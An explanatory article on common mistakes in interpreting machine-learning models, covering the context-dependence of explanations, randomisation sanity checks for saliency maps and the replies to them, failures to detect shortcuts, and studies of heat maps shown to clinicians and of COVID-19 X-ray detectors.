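# Common mistakes in explaining machine-learning models: interpretability claims that leave out their context

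## What an explanation of a model depends on

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Banks use these models to decide on loans, hospitals use them to read scans, and chatbots run on them. An explanation of a model is an account of why it gave a particular output or how it produces outputs in general. Research on these explanations is called explainable AI or interpretability, and many writers use the two terms interchangeably.

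People ask for explanations when a good test score is not enough. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that this demand arises because training usually optimises accuracy on test examples, which can miss things that matter once the model is in use, such as whether a hiring decision is legal. A rejected loan applicant wants grounds for an appeal. The developer of a large language model may want evidence that the model does not deceive its users.

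An explanation of a machine-learning model depends on its context, which can include the trained model, a comparison case, the data examined, the rest of the network, and the question and who is asking it. A common mistake is to ignore this context and read a heat map or a labelled neuron as if it meant the same thing everywhere.

### Networks and the tools for examining them

Most of the models at issue are neural networks, which process an input through a series of layers. The input, such as an image, a sentence or a row of figures about a loan applicant, is represented as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values called weights, combines the results and passes them on. A neuron is a single unit in a hidden layer, which is a layer between the input and the output, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input. The last layer produces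 the output, such as a probability for each disease or for each possible next word. Training sets the weights. They start at random values, and an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the right answers on many examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

A researcher who has the model can inspect all of this arithmetic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the study of networks a strange science because the investigator knows every weight exactly, can repeat any experiment perfectly and can intervene at any point, yet still does not understand how the network works. The investigator lacks a description at a level people can use.

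Researchers use several tools to try to explain a network without changing it. An attribution scores each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a column of data) by how much it contributed to one output. A saliency map is an attribution over the pixels of an image, drawn as a heat map. Top-activating examples are the inputs in a dataset on which a neuron is most active, and researchers often name the neuron after whatever those inputs share. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true.

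Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that a network stores each concept as a direction, which is a fixed pattern of activation across many neurons, and fits in more concepts than it has neurons by letting these directions overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature and usually has a short verbal label.

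Other tools change the network while it runs. Steering adds a direction to the activations to see how the output changes. Ablation switches off part of the network to see what it contributed. Activation patching replaces an activation from one input with the activation from another to test its causal role. Researchers use experiments like these to look for a circuit, a small set of network parts that they believe carries out one behaviour.

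Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for something in the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. A label like "Golden Gate Bridge" on an SAE feature names a content, but the claim that the direction carries that content needs separate evidence.

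### Five kinds of context

Suppose a colleague asks why you took the bus. If they want to know why you didn't walk, the answer is that it was raining. If they want to know why you didn't stay at home, the answer is that you had a dentist's appointment. Both answers are true, but swapping them would confuse your colleague.

People seldom ask only why an event P happened. They ask why P happened rather than some other event Q, even when they leave Q unspoken. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought this point into the study of AI from philosophy and psychology after surveying more than 250 publications. Miller calls P the fact and Q the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer when the foil is leaving the door shut, but a poor one when the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that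 just as well.

Miller imagines a classifier that sorts pictures of arthropods by their body parts. It labels a picture a beetle rather than a spider because the animal has six legs, not eight. The legs can't explain why it chose beetle rather than fly, because flies also have six, so that explanation has to be the number of eyes. How important the legs were to the label "beetle" therefore depends on which other label it is compared with.

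Some philosophers doubt that all explanation works this way. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber think some questions have no foil, as when a curious person just wants to know how a fact came about, step by step. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites Ruben, who doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive and thinks older theories could account for them even if they were. The bus question still applies despite both objections, because it requires only that some explanations have a foil, and explanations of a model's decisions usually do.

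An explanation depends on the asker as well as the foil. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, give the example of Mo, who says he understands his fridge, meaning that he can keep food fresh in it. When the fridge breaks, Mo says he doesn't understand it. He knows as much about the fridge as he did before, but his purpose has changed from using it to repairing it.

An explanation depends on what is being asked and who is asking, the kind of context philosophers have studied longest. Explanations of neural networks also depend on four other kinds.

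An explanation of a trained model should depend on the model's weights, because they contain everything it learned. Some saliency maps barely change when researchers replace the network's weights with random ones. Such a map may look sensible but provide little information about what the network learned.

A reference is the standard of comparison. In another example from Nyrup and Robinson, a height of 180 centimetres is tall for a miner but short for a basketball player. An attribution score for an applicant's income likewise depends on the reference distribution, which is the set of other cases the applicant is compared with. The same income may count in someone's favour when the reference is all applicants but against them when it is only successful applicants.

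A researcher can notice only what appears in the data they examine. Top-activating examples come from whichever dataset the researcher searched, so they may show only part of what a neuron responds to. For example, neuron 221 in the language model BERT appeared to mean different things in different datasets.

The meaning of one part of a model or its input also depends on which other parts are present. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) relays an example from research on networks that classify graphs. Suppose a graph belongs to a class if it contains pattern A or pattern B, and a particular graph contains both. Deleting either pattern alone leaves the output unchanged, so a deletion test scores each as unimportant, even though the decision is based on them. Lipton gives an example from a simple statistical model of flu risk, in which the weight on vaccination can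 be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immunodeficiency.

### Anti-patterns, and true explanations that people stretch too far

The programmer Andrew Koenig coined the word "anti-pattern" in 1995. Software engineers had begun to catalogue design patterns, which are reliable solutions to recurring problems, and Koenig wanted a name for solutions that look just as good but aren't. Unlike a plain bad idea, an anti-pattern is common and attractive, and someone has already documented a better alternative. Later writers applied the word to project management and organisations.

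The term "anti-pattern" suits interpretability well. For example, competent people name a neuron after the ten examples that activate it most strongly because this is quick, gives them something to look at, and is often roughly right. It is an anti-pattern because it also regularly leads to conclusions that searching a second dataset would have prevented.

A false explanation misdescribes the model, and the remedy is to discard it. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that cites "employment stability" for a refusal when its model does not use that factor. Most of the trouble with explanations, however, comes from ones that are not simply false.

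An explanation that is true in the setting where it was established can fail when stretched to another. Lipton recounts a case from Caruana and colleagues in which a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This was an accurate account of both the model and the hospital records, because patients with asthma did die less often after doctors treated them more aggressively. But if the model were used for triage, those patients would lose the treatment that had kept them alive. The explanation is worth keeping because it reveals this danger, but it should state that it describes risk under the care patients were already getting.

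Two true explanations can seem to contradict each other. For example, a model trained on only a few examples, with twenty columns of random numbers as inputs and another random number as its target, can memorise accidental correlations. Every column then scores near zero for how much it helps to predict new cases, but several score high for how much they change the model's output. Both sets of scores are correct. A researcher who wants to learn about the world needs the first, and an engineer who wants to know what the model relies on needs the second. Someone who asks only which columns are "important" may get the wrong ranking for their purpose.

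### From one property to many purposes

In 1980, Bas van Fraassen argued that explanation is "a three-term relation between theory, fact, and context", and that philosophers had been wrong to treat it as a relation between theory and fact alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, in his account the context supplies the alternatives to the fact being explained and determines what kind of information is relevant.

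Machine-learning researchers came to a similar view through confusion over their own terms. In 2016 Lipton observed that papers repeatedly called models interpretable without defining the word, which covered several separate ideas. A model might be simple enough for a person to work through by hand, have parts that each make sense, or come from a training procedure with known guarantees. It might also be opaque but come with an explanation produced afterward, such as a saliency map. Lipton warned that a saliency map is local, so moving a single pixel may produce a very different map, and asked anyone claiming interpretability to give a specific definition first.

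Nyrup and Robinson turned that request into a general definition. A phenomenon is explainable to an audience, in a given conversational context, to the extent that the explainer can give the audience the information it needs to draw inferences about the phenomenon that serve the purposes at stake in that context. They applied the definition to a model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will regain consciousness. Its developers had called it interpretable, and it is a simple linear function of nine inputs that neuroscientists recognise. Nyrup and Robinson agreed that the model is highly explainable to researchers who want to compare it with earlier studies. They treated a physician's decision whether to deploy it and a physician's reasoning about one patient as separate purposes that need separate answers. *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0* (Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues, 2026)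 revises the framework, keeping faithfulness to the model as one ingredient of a good explanation and adding fit with people's goals, tools and settings.

Chaszczewicz doubts that any method explains well regardless of the task, because the same pattern recurs across images, text and graphs. Researchers introduce a method with simple demonstrations, later tests cast doubt on it, and further tests give conflicting results about when it works.

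The dispute over attention weights shows that an explanation can depend on the task. These weights are numbers inside a language model that set how much each word counts at a given step, and many papers had presented the heavily weighted words as the reasons for the model's output. Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that the weights did not consistently agree with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could leave the output almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this test was too loose because it altered the weights separately for each example. When they trained a whole model to find alternative weights, the alternatives were closer to the originals and seemed to carry less information. Other researchers then pointed out that the earlier studies had all tested one type of language task and that attention worked better as an explanation on others, which shifted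 the debate to which tasks it explains.

Trials with people have not settled the general question either. Chaszczewicz describes two studies of credit-card fraud that drew on the same group of experts. In one, performance was better with explanations than without. In the other, which changed the set-up slightly, there was no significant difference. Chaszczewicz advises treating an explanation method as a black box itself if it lacks guarantees for the task at hand. That seems about right for decisions about patients, but it may be too strict for exploratory research, where a rough hint can be useful.

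Martens and colleagues consider how explanations affect the people who receive them. They list seven ways in which an explanation can be bad: unfaithful, irrelevant, unstable, incoherent, revealing (of private or proprietary information), unnecessary and cherry-picked. An explanation can have many of these faults and still be true. For example, a bank might tell a woman that it would have approved her loan if she had earned more than $3,000, held her job ten years longer and asked for $100,000 less. This could be true of the model even if the bank withheld a shorter explanation, that the model would have approved her if she had been a man. Martens and colleagues also distinguish why the system denied applicants credit from why they are not creditworthy, two questions that applicants easily confuse. The model's workings explain only the denial.

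### Facts that do not depend on who asks

If an explanation is good only relative to a purpose, perhaps anything can count as one. Kitcher and Salmon argued against van Fraassen in 1987 that, with no limits on what counts as relevant, the position of the stars could explain the time of a person's death. Nyrup and Robinson accept a version of this objection, granting that astrology might serve if the only aim were to help a family that believes in it tell a coherent story about a coma. They add that truth is nearly always among the aims, above all in medicine, and that once somebody has fixed the purpose and the audience, whether an explanation does its job is an objective matter.

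According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, an explanation often seems to depend on the asker's interests only because the question leaves the comparison unstated. If the question is why this metal bar is bent while those others are straight, interests arguably no longer matter, because a proposed cause either accounts for the difference or does not. Likewise, if the question is why someone took the bus rather than walked, the rain is the right answer no matter who asks.

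Some facts about a network, such as its weights and its output on a given input, can be stated without further context. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and argue that a network that has learned a general method contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers may or may not manage to extract. They distinguish explanations that only predict the right outputs from those that are faithful step by step. An explanation E is faithful to a model M, over a distribution of data D, to the extent that the intermediate values E gives for each layer closely match M's actual activations on inputs from D. This definition doesn't depend on anyone's interests, but it does depend on the data, and an explanation that matches M over one distribution may not match it over another.

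Researchers disagree about whether a network has only one such explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it does. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true way to divide a network into parts, and compare the situation with biology, where cells, organs and ecosystems are all proper levels of study. They point out that the number and coarseness of the features an SAE yields depend on settings the experimenter chooses, with no principled way to pick among the results. This could be a defect of SAEs rather than a fact about networks. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) is harder to dismiss, because it held the explanatory goal and the standard of proof fixed and still found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour that met the standard, differing in the algorithm or in its location in the network.

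## Saliency maps that barely change when the network is randomised

It is a mistake to treat a saliency map as evidence of what a trained model uses just because it highlights what a person would have highlighted. If a network labels a photograph "bird" and the map traces the bird's outline, most people would conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape. But the outline is in the photograph whatever the network does with it. An edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness, draws a similar picture without any network or training data.

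A simple way to check a saliency map is to replace the network's weights with random numbers and see whether the map changes. Several popular kinds of map barely changed when researchers tried this in 2018, and researchers have argued since about how much that proves.

### How the maps are made

Most saliency maps start from a gradient. Let x be the image, written as a list of pixel values, and let S(x) be the network's score for one class, such as "bird". Gradient saliency is

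E(x) = ∂S/∂x

which gives, for each pixel, how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Input-times-gradient multiplies this number by the pixel's own value:

E(x) = x ⊙ ∂S/∂x

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The multiplication gives a sharper picture. It also helps when the score has levelled off, so that the gradient is close to zero even for a pixel that matters.

Integrated Gradients deals with levelling off differently. It starts from a baseline image that stands for missing information, usually an all-black one, and moves in small steps towards the real image. It averages the gradients at each step and multiplies the average by the difference between the real image and the baseline.

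Guided Backpropagation changes the gradient calculation, which passes numbers backward through the network's layers. Many networks use ReLUs, units that output zero when their input is negative. At each ReLU, Guided Backpropagation sets negative numbers on the backward pass to zero, which makes the maps look cleaner.

Grad-CAM produces a coarser map from the last convolutional layer of an image network. This layer holds a set of grids, each recording where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the score with respect to it, adds the weighted grids together and keeps only the positive values. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that map by the Guided Backpropagation map to add fine detail. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the image, each with a little random noise added.

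### An image with four pixels

Suppose an image is (0, 0, 1, 1), where 0 is empty background and 1 is part of an object. A simple model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so its gradient is its list of weights. The table compares made-up trained weights with made-up random ones.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient, trained weights | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0.5 |
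| Gradient, random weights | −0.7 | 1.2 | −1.5 | 0.9 |
| Input-times-gradient, trained weights | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Input-times-gradient, random weights | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0.9 |

Input-times-gradient is zero on the two empty pixels whatever the weights are, because the input there is zero. If brightness on the map shows only the size of each number, both maps are dark over the background and bright over the object, so the random model appears to have found the object as well as the trained one. For this model, Integrated Gradients with an all-black baseline gives the same numbers.

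The trained model's largest weight is on pixel 1, so filling in that pixel would raise the score more than filling in any other. Pixel 1 is still correctly zero on a map that compares the image with a black one, because it is empty in both. That zero would mislead someone who wanted to know which pixels the model is sensitive to.

The correlation between the two input-times-gradient maps is 1 if we rank the pixels by size and ignore their signs, but −0.33 if we keep the signs. Whether this method passes a randomisation test can therefore depend on how the researcher compares the maps.

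### The 2018 tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues randomised networks in two ways. In the cascading version, they replaced the output layer's weights with random numbers and redrew the maps, then repeated this for each layer down until the whole network was random. In the other version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others unchanged.

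"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" ran its largest test on Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and randomised the network in 17 steps. It also tested two smaller kinds of network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. It compared maps by the rank order of their pixel values, both with and without signs. For the ImageNet maps, it also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and a measure of whether edges in the two maps run in the same directions.

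Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights were randomised, so these methods passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps did not change on any network or dataset, however many layers were randomised. Input-times-gradient and Integrated Gradients behaved as they do on the four-pixel image. The shape of a bird was still visible in their maps after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomised. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when signs were ignored, but the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

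In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels instead of randomising the weights. They trained networks until the networks' predictions matched more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised its examples and does no better than chance on new ones. If a map stayed the same when diagnoses were assigned to CT scans at random, it could not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. The Guided Backpropagation map changed too, but it still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. In the input-times-gradient and Integrated Gradients maps, many signs flipped, but the digit was still easy to see.

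The paper also explains why edges show up so readily. In a network that slides a single three-by-three filter across the image, applies ReLUs and sums the results, the gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which nearby ReLUs are active. Across a uniform patch of the image, the pattern of active ReLUs stays the same, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, and so does the gradient. This happens whether the filter is random or trained.

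Adebayo and colleagues took a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their hands and drew a Guided Backpropagation map for one X-ray. They then randomised every weight in the network and drew the map again, and the two maps were virtually indistinguishable. A developer who used such maps to confirm that the network relied on the bones could have approved a network with random weights.

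### Replies to the tests

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the failures might come from the task rather than the method. An MNIST image contains one digit on an empty background. A random network responds to the digit because there is nothing else to respond to, and a trained network should respond to it too, so even a good method might produce similar maps for both networks. ImageNet photographs have a milder form of this problem, since many show a single centred object.

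They therefore designed tasks where the right map for a trained network would differ from the map for a random one. In one task, each image combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the one that belonged to a particular group of objects. Gradient saliency and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted the two photographs alike for a random one. In another task, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, and the Guided Backpropagation maps again differed clearly between the trained and random networks.

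Although the evidence consists of example pictures, it is enough to show that Guided Backpropagation can depend on the weights. But if a map of a hand X-ray looks the same for a trained network and a random one, a person can't learn anything about the training from it, even if the method works well on espressos and baboons. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map should depend on the model, but they doubt that the test can separate good methods from bad ones in general, and suggest comparing methods task by task.

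Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between two kinds of test. They blurred the patches of each image that a map scored highest and measured how far the network's output fell. On 1,000 ImageNet images, Guided Backpropagation did much better than gradient saliency, input-times-gradient or Integrated Gradients, although it does worse than all three when the weights are random. Several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the units of each layer in turn, also did well. Binder and several co-authors helped invent LRP, so they had a stake in this result, but their two main criticisms are mathematical and don't depend on it.

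One criticism is that the similarity measures give noisy maps good scores. SSIM includes a term for how much two maps vary together, which is about zero for two unrelated patterns of noise. A method that drew new random dots every time would therefore score extremely well without explaining anything. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise, which helps explain why they score well.

The other criticism is that randomising from the top down leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. When random weights give a group of activations a positive total, another group of the same size but at most a tenth as strong outweighs it no more than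 about 3% of the time, according to the formula in Binder and colleagues. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, so randomising a single layer in these networks may barely alter the output.

Binder and colleagues concluded that researchers should use the test only to check whether randomisation changes a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. They also report an earlier reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that Integrated Gradients passes if the map keeps the signs of the attributions. These are fair objections to the rankings, but they help Guided Backpropagation less than it might seem. The only error noise can cause is to let a bad method pass, so it can't explain why Guided Backpropagation fails. In the hand X-ray example, every layer was random, so no trained lower layers remained to keep the map the same.

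Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one version, they randomised the layers from the bottom up and averaged each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image to remove noise. Gradient-based methods then scored worse. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

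In another version they stopped comparing maps directly. They measured the entropy of each map, which is roughly how evenly its values are spread over their range, and scored each method by

q = (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

where ξ(e) is the entropy of the trained network's map and ξ(ê) is the entropy of the map after every weight has become random. A higher score is better, on the assumption that a random network should produce a more disordered map.

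This score put Guided Backpropagation above gradient saliency and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 order. All the methods' maps changed to some degree, so all the methods passed a yes-or-no test, but none was best throughout and all scored poorly in absolute terms. Maps of pure noise, used as a control, did not always come last. Hedström and colleagues also checked whether the tests' results stayed stable under small disturbances and shifted under large ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test and the two revisions scored between 0.52 and 0.74. The revisions were usually somewhat more reliable than the original, but tests with scores like these are a weak basis for choosing one saliency method over another.

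### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A map that passes a randomisation test depends on the weights in some way. Someone who has to approve a model also needs to know, for example, whether the model relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether explanations reveal such a shortcut to a person who does not already suspect it.

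The researchers deliberately added shortcuts to the images. In a set of hand X-rays, they put the tag "MGH" on images of children who had not reached puberty, so that a network could learn the tag instead of the bones. Other versions used stripes or a blurred background as the cue, and the researchers repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a model as relying on a cue only if it assigned more than 85% of images from other classes to the target class once the cue was added. For a normal model, that share had to be under 10%.

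When the tag was in the image, the maps of models that relied on it highlighted it. On the hand X-rays, the SSIM between these maps and an ideal map marking only the tag was 0.65 to 0.67 for gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and 0.81 for Guided Backpropagation. But the maps of normal models, which did not use the tag, also resembled the ideal map, scoring between 0.46 and 0.61. A bright tag on a map is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on the tag. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

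Someone who doesn't suspect the tag may only inspect images without it. On those images, Guided Backpropagation maps looked much the same for the two kinds of model, with an SSIM of 0.75. Maps from the other three methods differed more, scoring 0.35 to 0.39, which is only weak similarity by the paper's rule of thumb. The paper still counts this as a failure to detect the shortcut. That seems right in practice, because a developer usually has no clean copy of the model to compare with, and a map of an image without the tag can't highlight it.

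Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and the researchers warned only some about possible shortcuts. Among those without a warning, the median rating for a model that used a shortcut was 4 with no explanation and 3 with a SmoothGrad map. The maps seem to have made people more cautious without leading them to reject the model. The warning did not lower the SmoothGrad group's rating. Only one group rejected the model, with a median rating of 2. That group had both a warning and TCAV, a method that measures how much an output depends on concepts the user names in advance.

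*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply from the same year, argued that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all, and proposed a way to score different types of explanation on one scale. Even if that is right, a clean-looking map is not enough to rule out a shortcut.

### Randomisation tests in 2026

Researchers still run the 2018 test, now usually as one check among several. A reporting checklist, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), treats it as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass and still not help with the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends the same comparison with a random network for all kinds of interpretability methods.

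The test can still change how researchers read a result. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied it to a network that detects crop diseases, using 40 pictures of apple plants. With Grad-CAM, the correlation between the new and original maps fell to 0.39 once the final classifier was randomised. With SmoothGrad, it was still 0.81 after the last block of the network was randomised too, and fell below 0.35 only when earlier layers were randomised. SmoothGrad had also been better at locating the diseased spots. *FedXCrop* warns readers to discount that success, since much of the map came from the image rather than from what the classifier had learned.

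The choice of similarity measure also matters. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), after a network was fully randomised, the rank correlation between patches in its built-in map turned negative, and the overlap between the top tenth of patches was 0.109, about what chance would give. Yet cosine similarity was 0.963, which alone would suggest that the map had clearly failed the test. Cosine similarity is a poor guide here because smooth maps with no negative values score as similar. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves SSIM out of its tests, citing Binder and colleagues.

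Some methods still fail the randomisation test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image network and found that maps from one of its own methods, SplitLRP, kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. By contrast, the maps from every attribution method that *READ* (2026) tested on video models changed substantially. Its controls, which don't depend on the model, stayed at exactly 1.00. One of them always points to the centre of the frame, which can be a decent guess at where the object is.

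Other tests of saliency maps have not replaced this one. *HiLRP* (2026) compared 14 methods on 10 networks and found that no earlier method was reliable on every family of vision transformers, the design behind many current image models. One widely used measure of faithfulness gave results indistinguishable from noise in every case where it could be applied.

Vision-language models answer written questions about images, so a saliency map for one should also depend on the question. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) drew Grad-CAM maps for an image encoder of this type, using questions that did and did not match the image. The maps highlighted similar eye-catching patches in both cases. *Where To Look?* (2026) measured how much different parts of the image encoder contributed to the output, and found that this correlated only weakly with how well those parts lined up with the object in question.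 This held at every layer of CLIP, a widely used image-and-text model, and in larger models. A map that highlights the right object may therefore be weak evidence of what produced the answer.

In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested maps made from attention weights, which hospitals may be offered as explanations of chest X-ray readings. They covered each of an X-ray's 256 patches in turn and recorded how much the model's answer changed. For three versions of the medical model MedGemma, patches that received more attention tended to affect the answer slightly less, with correlations between −0.05 and −0.17. On a second set of X-rays, the correlations were slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06. The maps therefore probably carried almost no information about which patches mattered, rather than consistently highlighting the wrong ones. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had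 a higher correlation, 0.14, but it hardly used the X-rays, giving the same answer from the text alone in 99.1% of cases.

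## Heat maps shown to clinicians reading chest X-rays

It is a mistake to assume that an explanation helps every user with every decision. A heat map could pass every randomisation test without helping a doctor diagnose the patient. This matters in hospitals because regulators have hoped clinicians would use explanations to catch a model's errors. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, asks developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

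### A randomised study with a deliberately biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested that hope with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause.

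The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a model's predictions with heat maps and 231 to see the predictions alone. Each clinician assessed two patients without help, as a baseline, and six with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, researchers trained a model to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. This biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted bones, which lose density with age, instead of the lungs.

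Baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how far accuracy moved from there, in percentage points.

| Model | Heat maps | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard | Yes | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased | No | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | Yes | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heat maps did not undo the harm. With the biased model, clinicians who saw them did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may have helped a little or done slight harm. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have recovered less than two-thirds of the loss. With the standard model, the maps were associated with a further gain of 1.5 points, which is small given the width of the intervals.

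These were written cases, and the bias was cruder than most real ones. But a crude bias should be easier to spot, and according to an editorial published with the study, time pressure on real wards would probably make such errors worse. Training might help, since the radiology news site AuntMinnie reports that 66.7% of the participants did not know that a model could be biased by patients' demographics. But a warning alone may not be enough. In the dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues, a warning did not make people more cautious about SmoothGrad maps.

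### What a heat map leaves out

A heat map shows which areas of an X-ray affected the model's output, but not what the model detected there. If the map highlights the lower part of the left lung, the model may have responded to fluid in the lung, the border of the heart, a rib, or a texture produced by the X-ray machine. A doctor who is considering pneumonia will naturally think of the fluid, but that explanation comes from the doctor, and the map would look the same if it were wrong.

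The maps are also coarse. In one chest X-ray model that researchers tested with clinicians, Grad-CAM used a seven-by-seven grid, so each cell covered about 2% of the image and could easily contain several of these things.

The biased model's maps highlighted bones, which may have made them seem easier to interpret than they were. A clinician would have had to realise that bone density reveals age, that the model might be using age, and that its prediction therefore deserved little weight. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that clinicians must understand both the explanation and what it conveys.

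Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), argued that for decisions about individual patients, current methods were unlikely to deliver the benefits their supporters expected: trust among health workers, transparent decisions and less bias. Babic and colleagues made a related criticism the same year, calling the false impression of understanding a model "ersatz understanding", as HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) adds that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause.

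Heat maps can also miss the disease. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven heat-map methods with two radiologists' outlines of ten kinds of finding, such as a collapsed lung or a pacemaker. These outlines served as the correct answer, and three other radiologists marked the same X-rays to show how well a human expert would do.

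The study measured overlap by dividing the area two outlines share by the total area they cover. It also counted a hit whenever the brightest point on a map fell inside the correct outline. These measures can disagree. In one X-ray with fluid around the lung, the overlap was only 0.078, but the brightest point was a hit.

Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its average overlap was still 26.6% lower than the radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. It did worst on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. Its overlap was 56.1% higher than the radiologists' on consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

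The model was excellent at detecting whether an X-ray contained a support device, such as a tube or pacemaker, scoring 0.969 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the brightest point on the heat map fell on the device only 36% of the time. Either the model used other clues, or it used the device and the map failed to show this. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell which.

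According to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*, some clinical practices already used saliency maps for quality assurance. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the benchmark, told Harvard Catalyst that the maps were not yet reliable enough to validate a model's individual clinical decisions.

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors

Heat maps have been more useful to researchers checking a model before anyone used it on patients. Early in the pandemic, several groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained similar networks and investigated what the networks had learned.

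DeGrave and colleagues had good reason to be suspicious, because the X-rays with COVID-19 in the usual training data came from scientific publications and websites, while those without it came from a single US hospital. A network could therefore use any systematic difference between the sources to get the right answer. When they tested their networks on X-rays from hospitals in Spain, predictive performance fell by about half.

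Saliency maps suggested why. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also often highlighted arrows, image edges, the shoulders, and the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark left and right. The style of these letters differed between the sources.

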